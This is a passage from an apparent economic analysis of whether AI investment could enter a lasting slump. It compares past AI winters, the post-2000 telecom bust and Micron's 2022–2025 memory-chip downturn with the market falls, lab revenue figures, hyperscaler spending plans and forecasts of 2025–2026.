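Many of them relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T, estimated that it was doubling only once a year. A company that used the first figure to build two years ahead would have prepared for 157 times as much traffic, when the true increase was fourfold. Traffic doubling every year would then need more than another five years to fill the network. The companies in the earlier overshoot example made the same mistake by assuming that last year's growth would continue.

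Capital spending by American network operators peaked at nearly $120 billion in 2000 and fell to under $60 billion in 2003, according to their trade association, USTelecom. It did not pass $100 billion again until 2022, when it was still below the 2000 peak, even without adjusting for inflation.

Debt turned the fall into a wave of bankruptcies. Global Crossing, which owned cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, failed in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt, and a Singaporean investor later took control of it for $250 million. WorldCom failed that July owing about $40 billion. Equipment makers lost sales, and they also lost money they had lent customers to buy their products. Lucent, which owned the research centre Bell Labs, had promised about $8 billion of such loans. Its staff shrank by more than two thirds between 2000 and 2003 through layoffs, spin-offs and the sale of businesses.

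The research firm TeleGeography estimated in 2002 that companies were using only about 3% of the installed long-distance fiber in the United States. The figure exaggerates the waste, because digging a trench is expensive and extra strands are cheap, so builders sensibly lay many spares. But technical progress also added to the surplus. Engineers had learned to send many colours of light through one strand at once, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground.

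Better AI methods could add to a surplus of chips in the same way. Some customers would respond by using much more AI, but in the small model, tripling effective compute raises revenue by only about 55%. The owners of idle chips would therefore still be competing for too few customers.

Internet traffic grew by at least half each year throughout the bust, and the share of American adults online rose from about half in 2000 to about two thirds in 2005. Cheap capacity helped new services such as online video, but the companies that had paid for the cables earned little from them. Senator counts the internet as a boom that proved justified, "with growing pains". That is true of the technology, but the fall in capital spending lasted longer than either AI winter.

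### A memory-chip slump that ended quickly

Memory-chip makers also build expensive factories years ahead of demand, and they slump every few years. In 2022, people bought fewer phones and computers after the pandemic, and device makers used up their stockpiled chips. The accounts of Micron, the largest American producer, show how far the business fell and how soon it recovered.

| Micron's fiscal year | Revenue | Capital spending |
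|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $30.8 billion | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $15.5 billion | $7 billion |
| 2024 | $25.1 billion | $8 billion |
| 2025 | $37.4 billion | $14 billion |

Revenue halved in one year, a deeper fall than Symbolics suffered in two years. Capital spending dropped by about 40%, stayed low for two years and then rose above its previous level.

Several things helped memory chip makers get through the downturn. Nobody doubted that people would keep needing memory chips. Three companies make most of the world's main type of memory, and all three cut production, so prices recovered. Micron had enough cash to survive a loss of nearly $6 billion.

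It also had outside help, because AI data centers began to buy large amounts of its most expensive memory. The AI industry could not count on similar outside demand to end a slump of its own. But Micron's capital spending had recovered without that help before. It also dipped in fiscal 2020 and passed its earlier level the next year, before the AI boom began.

### The four cases side by side

| | AI, 1970s | AI, late 1980s and 1990s | Telecom after 2000 | Memory chips after 2022 |
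|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of funds | Governments, mostly military | Governments, venture investors and corporate customers | Lenders, shareholders and telephone customers | Mostly chip sales |
| Debt | Almost none | Little, but some long leases | Very heavy | Moderate |
| Demand during the bust | Hardly any commercial demand | Lisp machine sales collapsed, while AI inside other software spread | Internet traffic grew by at least half each year | Fell sharply, then recovered within about a year |
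| Technical progress during the bust | Slow but continuous | Slow in expert systems, faster in statistical methods | Fast | Fast |
| Length | About ten years in Britain, disputed in the US | At least until the mid-1990s, two decades by some measures | Over twenty years for capital spending | About two years |

Fast technical progress did not ensure a quick recovery. Telecom and memory chip technology both improved rapidly, but one industry's slump lasted ten times as long as the other's. A long slump could also happen without heavy debt, as it did in AI, which had little debt in the 1980s.

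Four cases are too few to give a useful probability. If we count three of them as long and treat the four as a random sample of investment slumps, the 95% confidence interval for the share of long slumps runs from about 20% to 99%. The sample is also not random, because people remember the worst busts and forget technologies, such as relational databases, that grew without a bust.

The telecom bust alone shows that rising use of a technology does not guarantee continued investment in it. Memory chips show that an industry can lose half its revenue and return to its old level of spending within three years.

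The telecom case probably overstates how long a surplus of AI chips would last, because fiber stays useful for decades, longer than chips do. If capacity is three times demand and demand grows by 50% a year, demand catches up in about 2.7 years if no equipment wears out, and in about 1.6 years if a quarter of the remaining equipment wears out each year.

### How far the present differs

AI revenue is far higher now than in the 1980s. The $105 billion combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 was about 500 times the Lisp machine market of 1986, or roughly 175 times after inflation. Investment has also grown. Senator compares the $1 billion of 1985 with more than $252 billion of corporate AI investment in 2024. No single official could now cut off most of the industry's money the way officials in Britain could in 1973.

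Large revenue only partly protects an industry from a bust. American telecom companies took in nearly $300 billion in 2000, about two and a half times their capital spending, and many still went bankrupt. AI revenue covers far less of AI capital spending, although the hyperscalers can fall back on their older businesses, which Global Crossing, one of the bankrupt telecom companies, could not do.

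The hardware business has also changed. Lisp machine makers were small companies competing against a much larger market for ordinary computers. Senator points out that today's specialised chips come from some of the world's best-funded companies. A cheaper general-purpose computer is therefore less likely to make AI chips obsolete, although newer AI chips can.

The greatest difference between today's models and expert systems is that today's models have kept improving with more compute, and customers have paid for the improvement. If both continue through a downturn, the telecom bust is a better guide to what would follow than the AI winter of the late 1980s.

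However, customers in the 1980s needed several years to discover how much their expert systems cost to maintain. XCON was a success, and it was still the field's favourite example when DEC employed 59 people to maintain its expert systems. Most companies have had only about a year to find out whether the software that coding agents write has similar maintenance costs.

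## What happened when confidence fell in 2025 and 2026

Doubts about AI have caused three sharp falls in share prices since the start of 2025. After the first two, the hyperscalers raised their spending plans and investors came back. The third began in October 2026 and has not ended. By December, a frontier lab's revenue was well below its own target, which had not happened during the earlier falls.

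### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several benchmarks and that anyone could download. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for the underlying model cost under $6 million. Investors began to doubt that American companies needed so many chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

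Good news about methods triggered the fall in confidence. In the small model, better methods raise revenue, and companies then buy more chips. Investors feared that companies would instead do the same work with fewer chips.

The hyperscalers did not cut their spending plans. Within two weeks, Microsoft and Meta confirmed theirs, Alphabet announced $75 billion of capital spending for 2025, up from about $53 billion in 2024, and Amazon announced about $100 billion, up from $83 billion. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, almost twice their quarterly average for 2024.

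Nvidia's shares did not regain their earlier price until June, partly because new American tariffs caused a separate market fall in April. Spending never dipped, which shows that a large fall in share prices need not change what hyperscalers build. It also means the episode provides no evidence about whether better models end a dip in spending.

### The bubble worries of late 2025

The next doubts were about money. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) lists heavy borrowing by AI companies, Sam Altman's admission that there was an AI bubble, and Michael Burry's bets against the boom. From late October to 20 November 2025, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 5% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 8%. The S&P 500 was back at a record high by 11 December.

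Meta's shares fell 11% in a day at the end of October, after it raised its spending plans. Three months later it raised them again. By Fitzgerald's count, the four hyperscalers planned in January to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, 40% above their annualized spending in the third quarter of 2025. By July the planned total was $720–745 billion.

In between, coding agents brought the labs a surge of customers, and the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026. This is the best example so far of better models easing investors' doubts. But most of the increase in spending plans came in January, before most of the revenue. The hyperscalers may have seen for themselves how useful the agents were, or they may have intended to spend the money anyway. The revenue surge is a more plausible cause of the later increase of up to $105 billion, though higher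 chip prices may explain part of it.

Ma quotes the investment strategist Dan Greenhaus, who points out that investors have treated every sign of weakness in the past three years as the end of the boom, and have been wrong each time. Nervous shareholders alone did not stop companies from building during those scares. But company earnings kept rising throughout, so this record is weaker evidence that building would continue through a revenue shortfall.

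### A false shortfall in October

In October 2026, some reports wrongly suggested that OpenAI had cut its revenue forecast for the year by $20 billion. The confusion began on 29 September, when Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times put the September figure at close to $50 billion. The Nasdaq fell 1.25% that day and Nvidia almost 3%. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Bubble Teetering on the Brink*, treated the difference as a forecast cut and a sign of weak demand for AI.

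Both figures described the same month. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the higher one to an attempt to count OpenAI's sales through cloud platforms at full price, the way Anthropic counts its own.

A simpler mistake may also have contributed. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) traces the $70 billion estimate to one unnamed investor, who made it after Sarah Friar said that OpenAI's run rate had grown 70% since the end of June. Earlier reports had put the run rate above $40 billion in mid-August, and adding 70% to $41 billion gives $70 billion. But the August figure included revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. The lower figure of $50 billion is easier to believe, because 70% growth would then imply a run rate of about $29 billion at the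 end of June, which fits the second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion given in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*. You and Bye's combined figure of $105 billion for August was therefore probably slightly too high.

Bloomberg reported on 9 October that OpenAI had told investors its run rate would reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year.

### A real shortfall in December

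Two months later, OpenAI's revenue did fall short. Its run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below its internal target, according to Wall Street Journal reporting described in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That implies a target of about $62 billion. To reach $70 billion by the end of the year, OpenAI's run rate would have to grow 40% in a month.

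The Journal's sources partly blamed GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. One early tester praised its ability to operate a computer but "genuinely hated" other aspects, and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Individuals and businesses increased their spending less than OpenAI had hoped, according to a Korean account of the same reporting (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*). OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing quickly and that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

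OpenAI spent heavily on a new model, but its revenue barely grew over two months, which illustrates the weak last link in the feedback loop. However, the model was on sale for only part of that time, and customers may need longer to adopt it.

At the time of the shortfall, Forlini reports, OpenAI was struggling to fill a $20 billion funding round even after reducing the amount and the valuation it sought. It also expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned. But the reduced valuation was still $1.25 trillion, 47% above the one in March, and OpenAI held about $130 billion in cash, enough for almost three years at the 2026 rate.

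That estimate is too optimistic given OpenAI's contracts. 박 puts the company's compute commitments at about $750 billion through the end of the decade. Paying that evenly over four years would cost almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current run rate. OpenAI therefore needs fast growth, much more outside finance, or suppliers who will renegotiate.

The shortfall is smaller for the two largest labs combined. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October, bringing their combined total to about $131 billion. In October, Reuters' sources expected Anthropic to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. If it does and OpenAI stays at $50 billion, the two will be 12% below their combined forecasts of $170 billion. In the small model, a 12% shortfall cuts purchases of new compute by 12%, but the industry's stock of compute would still grow quickly.

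### Lenders turn against the weakest builders

Credit tightened before OpenAI's growth stalled. Ma reports that the Iran war and high oil prices had pushed bond yields to their highest in more than 20 years, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was raising interest rates again. In October the yield on CoreWeave bonds due in 2031 passed 16% (Minevich, 2026, *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*).

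A bond's yield rises when its price falls. CoreWeave still owes the same interest on its existing bonds, but new lenders would want a return close to the higher yield for a loan on similar terms. Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion for chips and repays it in equal yearly payments over five years. At 9% interest it pays $257 million a year, and at 16% it pays $305 million. The chips would have to earn 19% more each year to cover the loan at the higher rate.

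Minevich also cites a Reuters figure that put the chance of CoreWeave defaulting within five years at nearly 63%, or about 18% a year. Estimates drawn from market prices usually exaggerate the true risk, because investors want a higher return for bearing it. The figure is still high for a company whose supplier, Nvidia, had agreed to buy its unsold capacity through 2032. Greenhaus argued that lenders were singling out CoreWeave's unsecured debt, one of the riskiest ways to invest in AI.

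Stronger companies could still borrow. Morgan Stanley expected companies to issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. They had issued almost $236 billion by the end of May, about $47 billion a month, and the forecast implied a similar pace for the rest of the year. Lenders were asking for higher yields and stricter terms, but Morgan Stanley did not expect them to lend less overall.

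By Minevich's figures, worldwide AI funding fell from $239 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $153 billion in the second and $103 billion in the third, a drop of 57%. One deal may account for most of the drop. If the first-quarter figure includes all of the $122 billion that OpenAI announced in March, funding for the rest of the market fell by only about 12%.

In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", Reuters reported. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of the lease payments on an Ohio data center campus for OpenAI. If OpenAI could not pay, Nvidia would have to cover those payments just as it lost one of its largest customers. Broadcom took on the same kind of risk when it guaranteed the loan for Anthropic's chips.

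### Spending plans barely changed

The hyperscalers reported third-quarter results in late October, three weeks into the sell-off. Fitzgerald's figures show how their plans for 2026 had changed during the year.

| Company | Plan in October | Change since July | Change since January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | none | up $20 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion | none | up $20 billion |
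| Meta | $135–145 billion | low end up $5 billion | up $10–20 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | down $5 billion | up by at most $30 billion (January figure estimated) |
| Total | $720–740 billion | top end down $5 billion | up by at most $100 billion |

Only Microsoft cut its planned spending, and it did so because of late deliveries. The four companies' plans do imply a pause in growth in the fourth quarter. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves at most $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, compared with just over $210 billion in the third. Spending had grown 22% between the second and third quarters. Their July plans already implied a similar pause, so the sell-off did not cause it.

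Investors were more worried about the older businesses that pay for the chips. Alphabet's cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), yet the company lost almost $500 billion of market value. Its advertising revenue had grown at the slowest rate in five quarters, according to *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report. Amazon's advertising grew 11%, the slowest since it began publishing the figure in 2022, and sales in its own online stores grew 2%. Amazon's results disappointed analysts even though they had allowed for the company moving its annual Prime Day sale out of the quarter.

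AI may be causing part of the slowdown. Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, acknowledged that the company earns less from searches in its AI Mode than from ordinary ones. If AI draws people away from pages with advertisements, progress in AI reduces the outside finance that pays for more compute. The growth models leave out this feedback. So far the effect has only slowed the growth of a very profitable business, and Google has often earned less from new kinds of advertising at first.

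### The falls of November

The Nasdaq had set its record on 6 October. The table shows the main events that followed.

| Date | News | Market reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Lower figure for OpenAI's run rate | Nasdaq down 1.25% |
| Late October | Alphabet's results | Alphabet down almost 13% in a day |
| 5 November | Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections | Nasdaq down 5.5%, S&P 500 down 4.4% |
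| Week to 12 November | CoreWeave's results | CoreWeave up 31% |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading | Anthropic up 17% on its offer price |
| 25 November | Continued selling of AI shares | Nasdaq 100 down over 4% |
| 4 December | OpenAI's shortfall and Nvidia's late accounts | Nasdaq down 2.4% |

The worst day for AI stocks followed the midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centers (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028 (The Korea Times, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*).

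The companies that depend most on continued building lost the most. At its lowest point that day, the PHLX index of chip makers was down 11.2%. CoreWeave fell 12% and its rival Nebius 15%, and both had lost at least half their value since 6 October. Amazon and Alphabet fell only 2–3%. Over October and November, the chip index lost a quarter of its value.

Two weeks after the election, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share sale ever, $17 billion more than its planned maximum. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. By 4 December the shares were 45% above their offer price. Investors were selling shares in chip makers and neoclouds, but they, or others like them, were still willing to pay for the next round of compute at the lab with the fastest-growing sales.

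### Was compute sold out?

CoreWeave's shares recovered some ground because its results suggested that customers wanted more compute than it could supply. According to *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026), chief executive Michael Intrator said the company was "largely sold out through 2027". CoreWeave had about $132.5 billion of contracts still to fulfil, ten times its expected revenue for 2026. Oracle, which also rents out AI chips, was renewing contracts at 20% higher prices and had 97.9% of its chips in use.

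The rising price of older chips is the best evidence of a shortage. CoreWeave's prices for two earlier generations of Nvidia chips rose 30–50% in a quarter. Customers would not pay more for older chips if they could easily get new ones. The increases are large enough to offset the higher borrowing costs in the example above.

But Oracle's figures date from September, before the sell-off, and CoreWeave's cover the quarter that ended that month. By late November, The Information was reporting unsold servers and falling rental prices. Demand may have weakened within weeks, or the surplus may involve chips and locations that large customers did not want.

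A supplier with a full order book also depends on its customers being able to pay. OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle, which would be up to 45% of the $664 billion of contracts that Oracle had yet to fulfil as of September. On 4 December, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years.

Some forecasts of AI spending were already falling. The investor Stephanie Link said in November that companies might spend $3–4 trillion on data centers by 2030 instead of $7 trillion. Over four years, that averages $750 billion to $1 trillion a year, about what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, so under the lower forecast spending would stop growing but not fall.

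### Did better models restore confidence?

AI capability advanced quickly during the sell-off. In November Google released Gemini 4 Neon. Forlini reports that it was well received and was taking market share. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The problem had been open since 1859. Five days later, the Nasdaq 100 index fell by more than 4%, continuing what The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) describes as a weeks-long slide.

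On 4 December the Nasdaq closed at 24,187, slightly below its level after the fall of 5 November and about 12% below its October record. AI shares had not recovered, despite a month of strong models and historic proofs.

This counts against the simplest version of the hopeful argument, in which any impressive advance brings investors back. Few customers pay for proofs, and a proof is weak evidence of how much a company will spend on coding agents next year. Good financial news did more to bring investors back. CoreWeave's shares rose 31% in the week of its results, although this recovered only part of the earlier loss. The surge of early 2026 also came from a capability that businesses could use and pay for immediately.

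Five days or even a month is a short time for such a test, because the revenue from coding agents took months to appear in company accounts. If the models of November 2026 have a similar effect, it should show in results for the first half of 2027. Nobody knows how far AI shares would have fallen without the new models.

### Interest rates, politics and the division of the profits

Higher interest rates are one of several other causes that could explain the sell-off without a general loss of confidence in AI. A dollar due in ten years is worth 68 cents today at 4% interest, but only 61 cents at 5%. Higher rates also hurt companies that have to borrow, which fits the losses at the neoclouds.

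The timing fits an explanation based on interest rates less well. Rates rose in late summer, but the Nasdaq still reached its record on 6 October. On 4 December, AI shares dropped while the ten-year government bond yield fell from 5.08% to 5.02%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reports that traders had also reduced their bets on rate increases in 2027 after weak employment figures. Rates probably made AI companies more vulnerable, but they cannot explain that day's fall.

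Politics is the best explanation for the fall in share prices on 5 November. Shares in companies that supply data centers with power or equipment also fell, including those of GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and lost about 6%. But the sell-off had begun a month before the election, so it must have had other causes too. Limits on construction would also affect the loop differently from weak demand. As in the small model's electricity shortage, companies would have less compute than they want, while customers would remain willing to pay.

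On 3 December, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about suspected diversion of the company's chips. The next day, Nvidia confirmed that it would file its quarterly accounts late because of serious weaknesses in its internal controls, and its shares fell almost 8%. Nvidia is so large that this fall alone would lower any index of technology shares, but its rival AMD also fell by more than 8% that day.

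The remaining explanation is that investors changed their minds about which companies will profit from AI. On 4 December, the chip index fell 6.4%, while Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a record, according to the Chinese financial news site 每经网. A general loss of confidence in AI should have lowered Anthropic's shares too. Oracle and CoreWeave, which have large contracts with OpenAI, fell sharply, while most shares outside technology held up better.

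This explanation fits the differences between companies best, though Anthropic's share price is weak evidence. The company had been listed for only two weeks, and newly listed shares often swing widely because most of them are not yet for sale. If the explanation is right, the loop is running in reverse for OpenAI but still working for the industry, because customers who leave OpenAI for Anthropic still pay for compute. However, suppliers have borrowed and built to serve OpenAI in particular, and lenders may not wait while those suppliers look for new tenants.

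### The plans for 2027

The hyperscalers' accounts do not yet show a fall in AI investment, so the autumn of 2026 counts as neither a temporary dip nor the start of an AI winter. Record spending in the third quarter is weak evidence that investment will hold up, because companies had ordered most of the chips and buildings before share prices fell. Lead times are long enough that a loss of confidence in October might not reduce spending until well into 2027.

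The hyperscalers will probably publish their spending plans for 2027 with their next results, in late January and February. If the total is close to the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald expects, this scare will have affected their plans as little as the first two did. A total below the $720–740 billion planned for 2026 would be the first cut since the boom began.

Rental prices for compute would then help to identify the cause. They would rise if political limits on construction were holding back spending, because customers would compete for existing compute, and fall if customers wanted less AI than companies had expected. The autumn figures give some support to each explanation.

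## What forecasters and critics expect

Critics who expect a lasting downturn and optimists who expect a brief dip mostly accept the same figures for 2026. They disagree about what would follow if revenue disappointed. The critics argue that AI revenue will fall short and investors will cut back. They argue that AI progress will then slow, because it depends on those investors' money, and that slower progress will keep revenue down. The optimists doubt each of these steps and also have other reasons to expect a recovery.

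### The case for a lasting downturn

In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, the economist Servaas Storm (2025) argues that AI revenue will fall short. He cites a calculation that OpenAI's revenue would have to grow from $13 billion in 2025 to $983 billion in 2030 to support $1.4 trillion of planned infrastructure. That means growing about 2.4-fold every year for five years, and Storm calls such targets "insane".

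OpenAI roughly kept to that pace for the first year, although its run rate had stopped growing by November 2026. Four more years at that pace still looks unlikely, so Storm may prove right about the total.

Storm writes that 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users paid for it, but miscalculates this as about 4 million people instead of 40 million. At a minimum of $20 a month, 40 million users would pay $9.6 billion a year, three times what Storm thought OpenAI earned from individual and business users of ChatGPT combined.

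Storm also expected the cost of running models to outgrow revenue, because newer models generate far more text per request. The price of a given amount of text fell by 98% in under three years, but a typical business request grew to need 100 times as much text as it did in 2021. On those figures, each request costs about twice as much to answer. But customers who pay by use also pay for the extra text. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was almost seven times what it spent serving customers.

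The paper makes an exception for specialised tools, including coding tools, which Storm expected to pay off without huge spending on chips. However, the coding agents that brought in so much revenue in 2026 run on the large general-purpose models that Storm expected to fail.

Customers could still conclude that they are paying too much for those agents. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news digest from a site that tracks AI predictions, describes a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people could not review the code fast enough. Companies that notice this might use the agents less or pay for more AI to review the code.

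The economist Paul Krugman (2026) worries in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* that even if AI makes the economy much more productive, today's AI companies may not keep the profits, because open Chinese models offer most of the performance at a fraction of the cost. He wrote in November that investors had valued the hyperscalers as if each would be the next Microsoft, when they might turn out like WorldCom, which went bankrupt in 2002.

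That comparison suits a frontier lab better than a hyperscaler, which earns large profits outside AI. But competition is a serious concern for the loop, because low prices leave less money for the next round of compute even when customers are very happy. Krugman says he is less sure about this bubble than he was about the housing bubble 20 years ago. The article's main evidence is that in September the total value of American shares, relative to the size of the economy, was well above its dot-com peak. That suggests shares were expensive, but it doesn't show how much companies will spend on chips.

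If revenue falls short, investors then have to cut back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, warns that companies may sharply reduce investment in larger models if revenue disappoints. Storm expects debt to make the reaction worse. Much of the borrowing goes through special-purpose vehicles, separate companies that keep the debt off the builder's accounts and pay up to two or three percentage points more in interest. The chips backing the loans may be obsolete within two or three years.

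How soon this would matter is less clear. Storm cites a JPMorgan projection that data centers would need about $700 billion of funding in 2026, which the hyperscalers' cash and high-quality bonds could probably cover. By 2030 they would need more than $1.4 trillion, which exceeds what those sources can currently supply. Finance would then limit growth even without a panic, but if spending levelled off at twice its 2026 amount, that would not be a downturn.

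In *Bubble Bubble Toil and Trouble*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) disputes the claim that better chips make older ones obsolete. He argues that older chips do not become worthless while demand exceeds supply. The rental price of older chips was rising in October 2025 and was still rising in the third quarter of 2026. The unsold servers reported in November 2026 are the first real evidence for the claim he disputes.

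Storm's argument about construction also undercuts the argument about debt. Storm argues that shortages of workers, turbines and grid connections will stretch the time needed to build a large data center from two years to seven or more. Makers of gas turbines are expanding slowly because a new factory takes decades to pay for itself and they doubt that the boom will last that long. But Storm also predicts a glut of data centers and a price war. If companies cannot build the data centers, the glut will be smaller and lenders who financed the existing ones will be safer.

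The critics' next claim, that progress depends on investors' money, has more support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chip production could allow training runs in 2030 with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, ten times more than current growth rates imply, but only if investment continues. Nobody knows whether it will, which the report cites as a major reason future capabilities are uncertain. In the small model, too, the length of a slump depended mostly on how much of the progress in methods came from compute.

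AI progress might slow even if spending did not fall. Impatient investors could demand profits, and a lab might respond by moving staff from automating AI research to building products such as customer-service agents. The lab would then have to fund new data centers from sales, which usually grow more slowly than a lab's fundraising in a boom. The choice between research and revenue looks less stark than it did in early 2025, because coding agents are now among the labs' best-selling products and also do part of their research.

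Finally, the argument requires slower progress to keep revenue down. Storm thought that larger models were already bringing diminishing returns, and wrote that general-purpose AI products "are never going to actually work right". This is the weakest part of the paper, given how well those products have since done in mathematics and programming. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, is a better example. It improved about as much as expected from its extra compute, but OpenAI withdrew it anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the case to show that technical gains need not bring matching economic value.

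If AI progress stalls, competition from cheap rivals is the most plausible reason revenue would stay low. A lab can charge more than the makers of open models as long as its models are better. If it stopped improving them, those rivals could catch up within months, and prices would fall even as more people used AI. The rivals would also slow down, since many of them train on the output of the best models, but matching an existing model is easier than building a better one.

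The critics' argument depends on all four steps happening. If each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be 24%. At 90% each, it would be 66%. Storm's claim that the strategy "must fail" therefore requires near certainty at every step. A long slump could happen in other ways, though. In the telecom bust, companies stopped building for years while the technology kept improving.

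### The case for a brief dip

The optimists' first reason is that existing models are still spreading. According to You and Bye, this should keep revenue growing for a while even without better models. They describe growth as a stack of S-curves, in which each new ability starts slowly, spreads fast and then levels off. Chatbots were one such curve and coding agents another. How much growth is left depends on how many more such abilities are to come, such as running large projects or doing most office work, and nobody knows how many there will be.

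Revenue growth from wider adoption would help the labs in a slump, but it might not be enough for lenders who had relied on a faster forecast. If they had expected revenue to triple and it rose by half, it would be only half of what they had expected, even though AI use had grown. The argument also assumes that customers would keep paying current prices, which they might not do if progress stopped and cheaper models caught up.

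A second reason is that some of the companies involved are very rich. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a forerunner of the 2026 safety report, estimated that large technology companies had enough cash to pay for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the latest ones at the time. It expected runs larger than that to be harder to finance.

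The companies have since used up much of that room, mostly on data centers rather than single training runs. Their older businesses could still pay for a smaller program, so Google's frontier research could survive even if the independent labs failed.

The labs could also pay for a good deal of compute themselves. If a gigawatt costs $10–15 billion a year, OpenAI's $50 billion of revenue would cover three to five gigawatts, with nothing left for other expenses. The company had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Without new investors, it could therefore keep running at roughly its recent size but could not meet its much larger commitments.

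Governments might help finance AI investment, especially if the United States or China feared that the other would take the lead. Storm notes that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested in November 2025 that a government loan guarantee might be necessary. Such help is hard to count on after an election in which American voters backed limits on data centers.

Optimists also expect better methods to get more out of the chips that companies already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. It adds that by 2030 models might need 10 to 100 times less compute for the same capability if methods improve at the fastest estimated rate. That range is cautious, because over four years it implies improvement of roughly two- to threefold a year, while the report's fastest estimate of sixfold a year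 would give more than a thousandfold.

A slump could leave researchers with more compute for a time, if they kept their jobs. If cloud customers rented fewer chips, the owners could use the idle ones for their own experiments, because the electricity to run them costs far less than the chips did. All the estimates of progress in methods come from years when compute was growing quickly, so they may overstate how much progress the same researchers could make with a fixed amount.

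The last reason is that visible progress may bring investors back. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* described how substantial improvements could raise market confidence and justify more spending. This fits early 2026, when coding agents brought in a surge of revenue, but fits poorly with the following autumn, when AI shares fell despite strong new models and famous proofs.

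Chips still arriving from old orders may support the optimists' view, and investment does not have to fall when share prices do. Nvidia's shares lost more than half their value in 2018 and again in 2022, and the AI boom began soon after the second fall. However, companies now rely much more on debt and share sales to pay for chips, so a crash today would probably affect construction more.

Mowshowitz concludes that a crash would have at most a modest effect on when very powerful AI arrives. Most of the time, he writes, a fall in prices would "presumably slow down progress slightly". He allows for exceptions, such as a fall caused by real evidence that AI was reaching its limits. He also allows for a cascade, in which a modest disappointment lowers prices, which weakens companies that depend on them and lowers prices further.

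A commenter on the LessWrong post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* estimated that the bursting of an AI bubble might reduce the compute of models in 2031 by up to a factor of three. Optimistic projections gave those models about 200 to 400 times the compute of models in use when the comment was written. At the growth rate this implies, a threefold reduction is only about one year's progress.

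The loss could be larger than a factor of three. In the small model's compute-driven case, a two-thirds cut in investment left compute nearly a factor of seven below its old path by the time financiers returned. A factor of three is plausible for a short scare or a shallow cut, but it is too low for a long slump, and using it to argue that the slump will be short would be circular.

### Forecasts that can be checked

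Few people on either side have made predictions precise enough to be proved wrong. One exception is Remmelt Ellen, who wants governments and organisers to restrict AI companies. In 2024, Ellen estimated at least an 80% chance that AI investment would fall sharply within five years, AI shares would also crash, and both would stay down for at least three months.

Ellen soon raised the estimate to 90%, then cut it to 40% after technology leaders gained influence over the new Trump administration. In 2025, Ellen called that cut an overreaction and raised the estimate to 50%, then 60%, then 70%, partly because Microsoft was cancelling data center deals. The forecast runs until August 2029. A three-month fall would satisfy it, so Ellen could be right about a crash even if the optimists are right about a recovery.

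In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds* (8 April 2025), Remmelt Ellen offered to pay $3,125 if there was no AI crash within a year and receive $25,000 if there was one. On those terms, Ellen would profit on average if the chance of a crash was above about 11%. The offer did not define a crash.

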